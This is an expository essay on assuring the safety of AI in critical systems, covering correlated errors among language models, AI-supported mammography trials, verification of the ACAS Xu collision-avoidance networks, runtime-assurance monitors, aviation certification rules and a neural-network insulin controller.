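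Knight and Leveson's experiment used one problem, solved mostly by students, and they limited their conclusion to it. Voting can still remove many failures when independence doesn't hold, but an engineer can't multiply two failure rates and take safety credit for the product. Two checkers that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 would jointly fail on 1 in 100 million if they were independent, but showing this directly would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability, and that the arguments for assuming it without an experiment are too weak.

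N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. It is doubtful that the versions would fail independently if similar models write them all.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors in the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. On another set, with more options per question, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.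 In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages describe which wrong answers two models gave, not how often both were wrong, so they are not values of r. They still matter when three models vote. Two models that make the same mistake outvote the third, but if they make different mistakes and the third is right, all three disagree, which shows that there is an error.

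The same weakness affects a model that grades another model's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Buying the checker from a different company therefore gives only modest protection, and the trend with accuracy suggests that better models won't remove the problem on their own.

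### What happened in the clinic

Arithmetic can show how well a person and an AI might perform together, but not how people behave when working with an AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on that behaviour. It reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI scored each examination first. Examinations with high scores went to two radiologists, and the rest, which were the majority, went to one. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

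| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial's human benchmark is unusually solid because women were randomly assigned to the two groups, and both groups went through the same screening programme over the same months. Robotaxi companies have to reconstruct their human benchmarks from police records.

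The most important row shows cancers that surfaced between screenings, because these include the ones that readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with two radiologists, and it did, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer surfacing later. Some of the extra cancers would have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and finding those early may save lives. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

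Trials elsewhere used AI in other roles. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, includes one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and the programme found about as many cancers as before. In a Korean study, where one radiologist normally reads alone, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The meta-analysis advises against averaging these results with the Swedish one because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

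A good overall result can include worse performance on particular cases. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten experienced readers from England's national screening programme examine 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

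Whether a checker does net harm depends on these cases. If the person in Radpour's example caught 39% of the hazards that the model missed, the pair would miss 18% of all hazards, hardly better than the 20% that the person missed alone. At 71%, they would miss 9%. The 39% and 71% rates come from a small experiment. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports 28 AI errors in the 60 cases, far more than a clinic would see. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, because readers who often see errors may learn to distrust the AI, and readers who rarely see one may stop looking for them. The Swedish results already include any such losses, and the gains from that AI were at least large enough to offset them.

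### Warnings and verdicts

When an AI marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can check it in a few seconds, but checking a diagnosis the AI proposes can take as much work as reaching one independently. Sánchez suggests this as a reason AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended reasoning, though no trial has tested the idea directly.

In one trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access gained little from it. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

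In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

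Two tasks from a single research group show the difference. On both, the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 88% |

The last column applies Radpour's arithmetic. The bird-watchers came close to the calculated result, while the review-readers did worse than the AI would have alone. Only one partner needs to notice a hazard, provided that a quick look can confirm it. But when the task is to reach a verdict such as "fake", one partner being right helps only if the person can tell which one it is. The review-readers were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and they were also not good at judging when the AI was wrong.

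The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when AI systems were much weaker. As models improve, there will be more tasks where the AI alone does better and giving a person the final say makes the result worse. This supports letting the AI decide in those tasks, at least when only average accuracy matters. It leaves open who should catch the AI's rare, serious errors, which barely affect the average.

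*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed patients from written cases. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects carried over to practice, a group of hospitals would do worse on average than without AI once more than about 20% to 28% of its clinicians used the biased model and the rest used the accurate one. But a hospital normally installs one model for everybody, so a bias is likely to affect all of its clinicians at once, which makes it a common-cause failure.

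Explanations made little difference. Clinicians who saw them alongside the biased advice still did 9.1 points worse than with no AI, and the small improvement over biased advice alone could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explanations or displaying the AI's confidence.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 test cases had a wrong one, so these figures show that experts can be misled, but not how often it happens. Training doesn't fully protect people either. Forty-four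 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them planted errors, though the study had no untrained group and so can't show how much the course helped. The problem isn't unique to machines, since doctors in another experiment did about as badly with wrong advice that they thought came from a human expert.

### Keeping the second check separate

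These results support having the person reach a judgement before seeing the AI's. Stein recommends this for safety-significant findings, but accepts that it takes too long to do for everything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study that worked this way. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if both had passed it. The AI could therefore add cancers to the discussion, while a low AI score could not lead the readers to overlook one. This arrangement saves no reading time. In the larger Swedish trial, using the AI cut the number of readings by 44%, because a single radiologist read most examinations with the AI's marks on the screen.

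Separate judgements also keep the person in practice. In four Polish clinics, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Changes in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and no other study has yet confirmed the result. If the doctors did lose skill, a clinic can't assume that they will be as good as they used to be when the software is down.

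Anyone who wants to claim safety credit for an AI checker can measure most of this with planted hazards. The test has to cover the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and record which hazards each one missed. The hazards the person misses are the important cases, but they are scarce. If the person notices 80% of 200 planted hazards, only 40 are left for the AI to catch. If the AI catches 28 of those, its true catch rate for hazards the person misses could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

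## A neural network that steers aircraft apart

When two aircraft are on a collision course, there may be only seconds to choose a turn. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system developed for unmanned aircraft under the FAA, makes this choice once a second. It uses the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and a nearby one, called the intruder, and signals the remote pilot to turn left, turn right or stay on course. Its designers stored these decisions in a very large table. Researchers then trained small neural networks to approximate the table, and these networks became one of the most popular test cases for mathematical proofs about AI.

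### From a table to 45 networks

The designers did not write a rule for each kind of encounter. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which every action leads to various next situations with known probabilities, and penalised both near collisions and disruptive alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the possible outcomes and gave every action a in every situation s a score Q. In flight, the system looks up its situation and picks the action with the best score:

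a* = argmax Q(s, a)

Seven numbers describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five possible actions are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The table stores a score for each action at 120 million grid points, for a total of 600 million numbers.

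That was too many for the onboard computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the full table at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics had perhaps 120 megabytes available. Modern memory would hold the table easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different action from the table at more than 6% of the grid points. A 2.4-megabyte neural network differed from the table at about 2%.

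The network and the table disagree on two percent of the grid, or about 2.4 million situations. Many of these disagreements are harmless, because the two best actions often have nearly equal scores. But the network did worse on turn advisories, reproducing only 90–94% of the table's. It reached that rate only when training included a special penalty for changing the preferred action. With an ordinary measure of error, it reproduced 72–74%.

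In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network nevertheless did better than the table it had copied, with 1.27 near collisions per 10,000 encounters against the table's 1.55. Julian and colleagues explain that the table's values jump from one grid point to the next, while the network's vary smoothly. But the network was 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. The first set had 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated table. After two changes to the training data, the networks' rate fell to 1.45. That is about 21 fewer near collisions than the table over ten million encounters, a very small difference.

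No fielded version of ACAS Xu is publicly known to use these networks. The system flew on a NASA test aircraft in 2014, and *DeepSafe* (2017) reported that the FAA was exploring a version with the 45 networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of large tables and proposes a way to shrink them without a network.

### What the proofs covered

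Researchers can't simulate every possible encounter, so simulations may miss a bad decision. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for proofs about the networks' behavior. Each of the 45 networks contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given pattern of which units are passing numbers on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns, too many to check one by one.

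Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a stated property. It temporarily lets units break their rule, then repairs them one by one. The program splits the search only after a unit has needed repair five times, creating one case where that unit is "on" and another where it is "off". If it works through every case without finding a violation, none exists. The researchers tested ten properties, seven of which are shown here.

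| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated action | 36 | Violated by 35 |
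| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advice is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The other three properties each concerned a single network, and Reluplex proved them all.

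Someone who knows the aircraft has to decide whether a violation found by a verification tool matters. The 35 networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which the researchers judged acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The last violation was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the plan was to retrain the network. *DeepSafe* adds that specialists on the system looked at some other counterexamples, in which a small change of input altered the advice, and dismissed them as unimportant border cases.

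The 41 successful proofs for the score limit took about 110 hours of computing in total, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results carried a small risk of numerical error.

All ten properties concern a network's output at a single moment. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that a safety guarantee must also account for how the aircraft move. A network can order the correct turn too late, or reverse it a few seconds afterwards. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), nobody had yet proved that the 45 networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

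### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for that proof but found collisions. They started with every way two aircraft can come within 500 feet with no vertical separation, and divided these into 1.27 million groups. For each group they traced the aircraft's paths backward one second at a time, keeping only those on which the networks would have given the advice that led there. A path that reached back to a distance of more than ten nautical miles, where the system is not yet active, was a complete encounter ending in a near collision. They rounded the inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed each encounter on the original networks without rounding.

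The assumptions favoured the networks: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft turned the moment it received advice, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found failures, usually in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get clear in time. A longer range might prevent this failure.

More worrying is a tail chase in which the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. In another encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180° to +180°. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the networks' input scale.

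Bak and Tran proved that a version of the network with rounded inputs is safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). Airliners cruise more slowly than that, so the proof covers few of the aircraft that would use the system. Bak and Tran found another failure between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters under the same ideal conditions, in batches of 1.5 million. They found about 17 near collisions per batch when the vertical separation was zero throughout, but only about one in every 14 batches when the aircraft were converging vertically. In 150 million encounters with zero vertical separation, no failure involved an own-aircraft speed above 453 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

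Compression may not have caused the failures, since the original table might steer the same way. But the failures show a weakness in the usual measure of collision avoidance, which compares near collisions with and without the system across many simulated encounters. Like Waymo's crash comparisons, this measure can show a large average improvement even when the system causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

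### Storing the network's mistakes

One remedy is to keep an error-prone network and store a list of its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks at every point of a table's grid and saved the table's answer wherever a network's answer differed. In flight, the system would check this list first and use the network only for situations not on the list. The combination therefore matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network, though a worse network needs a longer list.

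On average, the networks were right at 99.65% of points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. The two systems took up about 5 and 230 megabytes respectively, and the list of mistakes made up over 99% of the larger one. Christensen and colleagues used simplified, open-source stand-ins for ACAS X, and the horizontal one fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. They estimate that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with about 54,000 in one of their horizontal tables.

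A real aircraft is nearly always between grid points, and a match at the grid points doesn't guarantee a match between them. Rounding the inputs to the grid before consulting the system would solve this problem, though it would make the steering slightly coarser. Bak and Tran favour rounding for a similar reason, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table that a computer can check entry by entry.

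A network that copied the table perfectly would also copy its faults, including any penalty the designers set wrongly. The updated table allowed about 1.5 near collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, and proving that the network matches the table would not change that rate. Such a proof also would not cover a false position reading, a remote pilot who responds late, or an intruder that manoeuvres in a way the designers thought unlikely. Some methods can allow for sensor error and pilot delay, but only up to chosen limits, and so far only on simplified systems.

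### One failure in a billion hours

While a robotaxi company can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, aviation regulators set fixed failure targets. The strictest target, mentioned earlier in connection with the 737 MAX, allows each type of potentially catastrophic failure to occur about once in a billion flight hours.

The number does have a historical basis. Regulators started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures:

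10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Past accidents, including those caused by people, thus helped to set the limit, but a new component is not allowed a higher failure rate because it replaces a person. Suppose a pilot performs a routine action once an hour and gets it wrong once in a thousand times. If that error were catastrophic by itself, a machine with the same record would fail a million times more often than the limit allows. Airliners can tolerate the pilot's error because a second pilot, an alarm or spare time usually keeps it from causing an accident. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, applies the same principle to AI, whose introduction "cannot lower safety expectations".

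Demonstrating such a low rate is another matter. Butler and Finelli, whose doubts about independent failures also apply to voting models, argued in 1993 that testing cannot do it for software. By the arithmetic already used for road deaths, 95% confidence in a rate below λ requires a failure-free test of

T = 2.996 / λ = 2.996 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night. If the software fails during the test and engineers repair it, they have a new program and need a new test. Butler and Finelli found that methods that extrapolate from a program's falling failure rate as engineers remove its faults also needed impractical amounts of testing.

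A computer can simulate encounters much faster than real time, so it can run enough of them to test for very rare failures. If an aircraft had one dangerous encounter every 100 flight hours (an invented figure), a limit of one failure in a billion hours would mean one in ten million encounters. Thirty million simulated encounters without a failure would be enough to show that the system meets that limit in simulation. The result would apply to real flights only if the simulation included each kind of encounter as often as it really occurs, including the rare kinds that nobody thought to simulate.

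Aviation therefore does not normally require a measured failure rate for software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write detailed requirements, trace the code to them and test it against them, with more rigour for more dangerous functions. This has worked well for ordinary code, but a network has thousands of trained weights, none of which can be traced to a requirement. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have fitted some machine-learning systems to the existing process as far as level C, which covers failures classed as no worse than "major". They conclude that the standard methods are not enough for more critical functions.

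### Runtime assurance

Neither tests nor proofs can guarantee that a complicated controller is safe, but an engineer can limit the harm it does. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha developed Simplex, a design that pairs a sophisticated controller with a simple, trusted one. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. Its normal flight-control software was new, but a second controller used the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

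The design depends on recoverable states, which are those from which the trusted backup can still keep the vehicle out of danger. A car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from a wall is undamaged but no longer recoverable. The monitor must therefore act well before anything has gone wrong. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates everywhere that the vehicle could be by the time the backup could take effect.
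3. If all of those states are recoverable, the switch passes the command on.
4. If any of them is not, the switch blocks the command and the backup takes over.

Control returns to the untrusted controller only when the vehicle is well inside the recoverable region. Otherwise, control might keep switching between the two controllers at the region's edge.

Take a vehicle that drives towards an obstacle at 20 m/s. Its backup does nothing except brake at 5 m/s², and it takes 0.5 seconds to take effect. The last distance d at which the monitor can hand over is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

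d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The monitor needs only pessimistic estimates of the speed, distance, delay and braking power. It doesn't have to assess the untrusted controller's competence or determine why the controller is still heading for the obstacle.

| Assumption | Handover distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 50 m |
| The distance sensor may read 5 m too long | 55 m on the sensor |
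| The controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m |
| The delay is 1 second | 60 m |
| The road is wet and the vehicle brakes at only 2.5 m/s² | 90 m |

The standards body ASTM International adopted this approach for aircraft in F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The standard describes a complex function, a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and a component that checks incoming data. The strongest evidence has to cover the parts that keep the aircraft safe, which can be simple enough to analyse properly. These parts therefore receive the safety credit, and the complex function receives little or none.

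The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement to guard against human error. Its Auto GCAS system calculates whether an F-16 is about to hit the ground, and if the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had passed out or lost their bearings.

### When the switch is wrong

A monitor that always assumed a wet road would hand over at 90 metres, and on a dry road nearly half of that distance would be wasted. Such false switches add risk because the backup can fail at any handover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one such error in a million, and the backup fails dangerously in one handover out of 100,000. Missed errors then cause one accident in a billion hours, and failures during necessary handovers cause one in 100 million. If the monitor also switches needlessly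 once every ten hours, the extra handovers cause one accident in a million hours, far more than the other two sources combined.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes, so the system waits until almost the last moment to act.

Waiting that long makes any error in the monitor's model more dangerous. If the model is set for a dry road but the road is wet, and the monitor hands over control 50 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle travels 10 metres during the delay and has 40 metres left to brake. It hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, even though the monitor, switch and backup all work as designed.

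*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a milder case, a robot arm for catching space debris. Monitors detected the faults researchers deliberately introduced. But trials on a physical test rig also showed that hardware limits got in the way of some requirements the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop of American researchers, notes that monitors lack ground truth during operation. They have to judge the system from sensor readings that may be wrong. If the monitor and the controller share a camera that misses the obstacle, neither will detect it. Separate sensors help with this common-cause failure, as they do on the revised 737 MAX.

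An aeroplane's backup might be to hold level flight, circle or follow a known route to a landing site, since it cannot brake to a stop in the air. A small multirotor drone can hover. In one project in the workshop report, a drone that inspects mines without satellite navigation retraces its path and lands after a failure. Each of these fallbacks depends on certain conditions. Circling, for example, is safe only while the fuel lasts and no other aircraft crosses the circle.

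With an intruder nearby, there may be no action that is certain to work. Bak and Tran acknowledge that no collision-avoidance system could guarantee safety against a faster aircraft whose pilot was trying to hit it. In ordinary encounters, the natural backup for the 45 networks would be the original table, but it did not fit on board. A simple rule such as "turn hard away" would fit easily, but it would succeed from fewer positions than the table does, so the monitor would have to take over earlier and more often.

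### Certification rules in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States had a complete set of final rules for certifying machine learning in aircraft. Europe's proposals were more detailed. EASA sorts AI into four levels, from analyzing information in the background at level 0 to advanced automation with little or no human intervention at level 3. Its March 2024 guidance covered AI that assists people or cooperates with them. In June 2026 EASA proposed extending the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It took comments until 12 August.

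That guidance is separate from the formal rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act, and said the specifications should maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the second proposal will connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules. EASA's list of its main AI publications for a September 2026 conference included the first proposal but not the second. That month Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

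In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, but it is not a certification standard. The agency had no draft aircraft-certification policy open for comment in late September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

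Industry is drafting a technical standard that both regulators could use, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies responsible for it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), expected to publish it in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

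The ACAS Xu networks would be an unusually easy case under any such rules because they stop learning before they fly, have only a few inputs, and have a table that gives the intended answer at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that their stored list of mistakes therefore meets several of EASA's proposed objectives automatically. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such table, so its developers would have to specify what counts as a runway in every kind of light and weather before they could prove that the network recognises one.

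## A neural network that doses insulin

At the University of Virginia, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues trained a neural network to copy a controller that doses insulin, much as the ACAS Xu networks copied a table. They then let the network run the insulin pumps of 15 people in a live control loop. The trial, published in 2024, was short and closely supervised.

### The pump can add insulin but not remove it

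In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes almost no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so people have to supply it themselves. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Later readings show the dose's effect. The usual aim is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and researchers report the share of time that trial participants spend in this range.

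The algorithm has less control over glucose than the tank controller had over its liquid. Insulin delivered under the skin takes an hour or so to reach full effect and keeps working for several hours. If glucose starts falling too fast, the pump can only stop adding insulin, so the person has to eat sugar.

Too much insulin and too little also do harm at different speeds. An overdose can deprive the brain of glucose, causing confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and occasionally death within hours, and a sleeping person may miss the warning signs. Glucose that stays somewhat too high damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Having no insulin at all is more urgent because the body burns fat and makes acids faster than it can clear them, a condition called ketoacidosis that can also kill. Pump users usually have no slow-acting insulin in reserve, so ketoacidosis can develop within hours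 of a pump stopping.

### What people get wrong by hand

Before a meal, someone who doses by hand does a sum like this:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ C + (glucose − target) ÷ F − insulin still active

C is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and F is how far one unit lowers glucose. A hypothetical person with C = 10 grams and F = 40 mg/dL is at 150 mg/dL, aims for 110 and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. The right dose is 60/10 + (150 − 110)/40 = 7 units. If they guess 80 grams, they take 9 units and in theory end up at 30 mg/dL, low enough to pass out. Forgetting 2 units that they took an hour earlier has the same effect. If they guess 40 grams, they end up at 190, just above the target range. People therefore have a good reason to underdose.

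They also skip doses, take them late, or take a second one because the first hasn't worked yet. C and F shift with exercise, illness and the time of day. People make no dosing decisions during the roughly eight hours they sleep each night, whereas an algorithm that gets a reading every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day.

Commercial systems automatically adjust background (basal) insulin, and most add small corrections, but the user still has to announce meals. Developers tried full automation early on. According to *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a 2023 review, they settled for these "hybrid" systems because glucose rose too much after meals. A controller that detects a meal only from rising glucose responds late, and its insulin then needs another hour to take full effect.

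### Copying a controller

The algorithm that Kovatchev's team copied, UMPC, is a form of model predictive control. Whenever new data arrive, it uses equations of human metabolism to forecast glucose under different doses and searches for the dose with the best forecast. Repeating this search takes computing power that a small pump may not have. The team therefore ran UMPC through about 4.5 million simulated days, covering varied bodies and habits, and trained a network to give the same doses.

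Kovatchev explains in *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency* that the network only multiplies matrices, which means it doesn't search. He adds that it did not learn during the trial, so the model was frozen, but he wants later versions to learn.

Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights why it recommended a particular dose. Kovatchev's team therefore stressed the need for safety supervision from outside the network, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026). Such supervision serves as the monitor in runtime assurance, and can be as simple as a ceiling on insulin per hour and a rule that stops delivery when glucose is low or about to be. In a trial of PEPPER, a different system that calculates mealtime doses, safety limits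 restricted about 5% of the recommended doses, so limits of this kind can take effect often. But a ceiling protects only against overdoses, and a rule about low glucose fails if the sensor reads too high.

### Fifteen people in a hotel

In this unblinded trial, each participant spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with UMPC, in random order. *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (Swenson, 2024) reports that they kept to their daily routines as much as possible. On average, they were 48 years old and had lived with diabetes for 26 years. They already used Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the same university's research. The trial's registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2023), excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis or severe low blood sugar in the previous year.

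| | Neural network | UMPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

The difference in time below 70 was about one minute per session. After adjustment, the difference in time in range was 0.63 percentage points. Nobody had an adverse event under either controller.

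Because no two days of a person's life are quite alike, the team also ran both algorithms in the background on identical inputs. Their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. That is tiny, but an average can hide a dangerous error. The average would be the same if the doses matched exactly at 999 steps out of 1,000 and the network's dose was 31 units per hour too high at the other. Over five minutes, that error would deliver 2.6 extra units, enough to lower the hypothetical person's glucose by about 100 mg/dL, and it would happen every three and a half days. There is no sign that the network made such an error, but a ceiling on delivery would catch one, which is a better argument for having a ceiling than anything in the table.

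The 15 participants spent a total of 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, on the network. If no serious events occur in that time, the calculation already used for road deaths shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 88 per person per year. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a six-month trial, users of an older commercial system had 1.82 severe lows per 100 person-years. Showing that the network's rate is lower would take about 165 person-years without a severe low, roughly 4,800 times the hotel trial's exposure. The hotel trial was too small even to establish formally that the network matched UMPC on time in range. It also excluded most of what makes diabetes hard to manage, such as a stomach bug or a kinked tube in the middle of the night.

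Rodrigues and colleagues found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, including this one. None reported that the AI had caused severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. That is reassuring about gross faults, but most of the trials were small or short, and the reviewers rated only one at low risk of bias.

### Patients as the benchmark

The hotel trial compared two machines, while Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) compared a machine with people. They randomly assigned 168 participants to six months with either Control-IQ or a pump that participants managed themselves with the help of a continuous sensor. Control-IQ users spent 71% of the time in range and the others 59%, according to NEJM Clinician, a difference of nearly three hours a day. Control-IQ users also spent less time both above and below the range.

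That is a fairly demanding human benchmark, because the people dosing by hand had good equipment. Automated dosing has also outperformed people with more basic equipment. NHS's *Six Months of Hybrid Closed-Loop Versus Manual Insulin Delivery* summarises a trial in which 120 adults either used a hybrid system or continued to prick their fingers and choose their own doses. The hybrid group had better glucose control and were happier with how they managed their diabetes. Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues (2026), in *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections*, found that adults and children could move straight from injections to an automated pump with no safety concerns, although the pump's maker paid for the trial. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* counts 1,752 people in randomised trials of conventional automated dosing.

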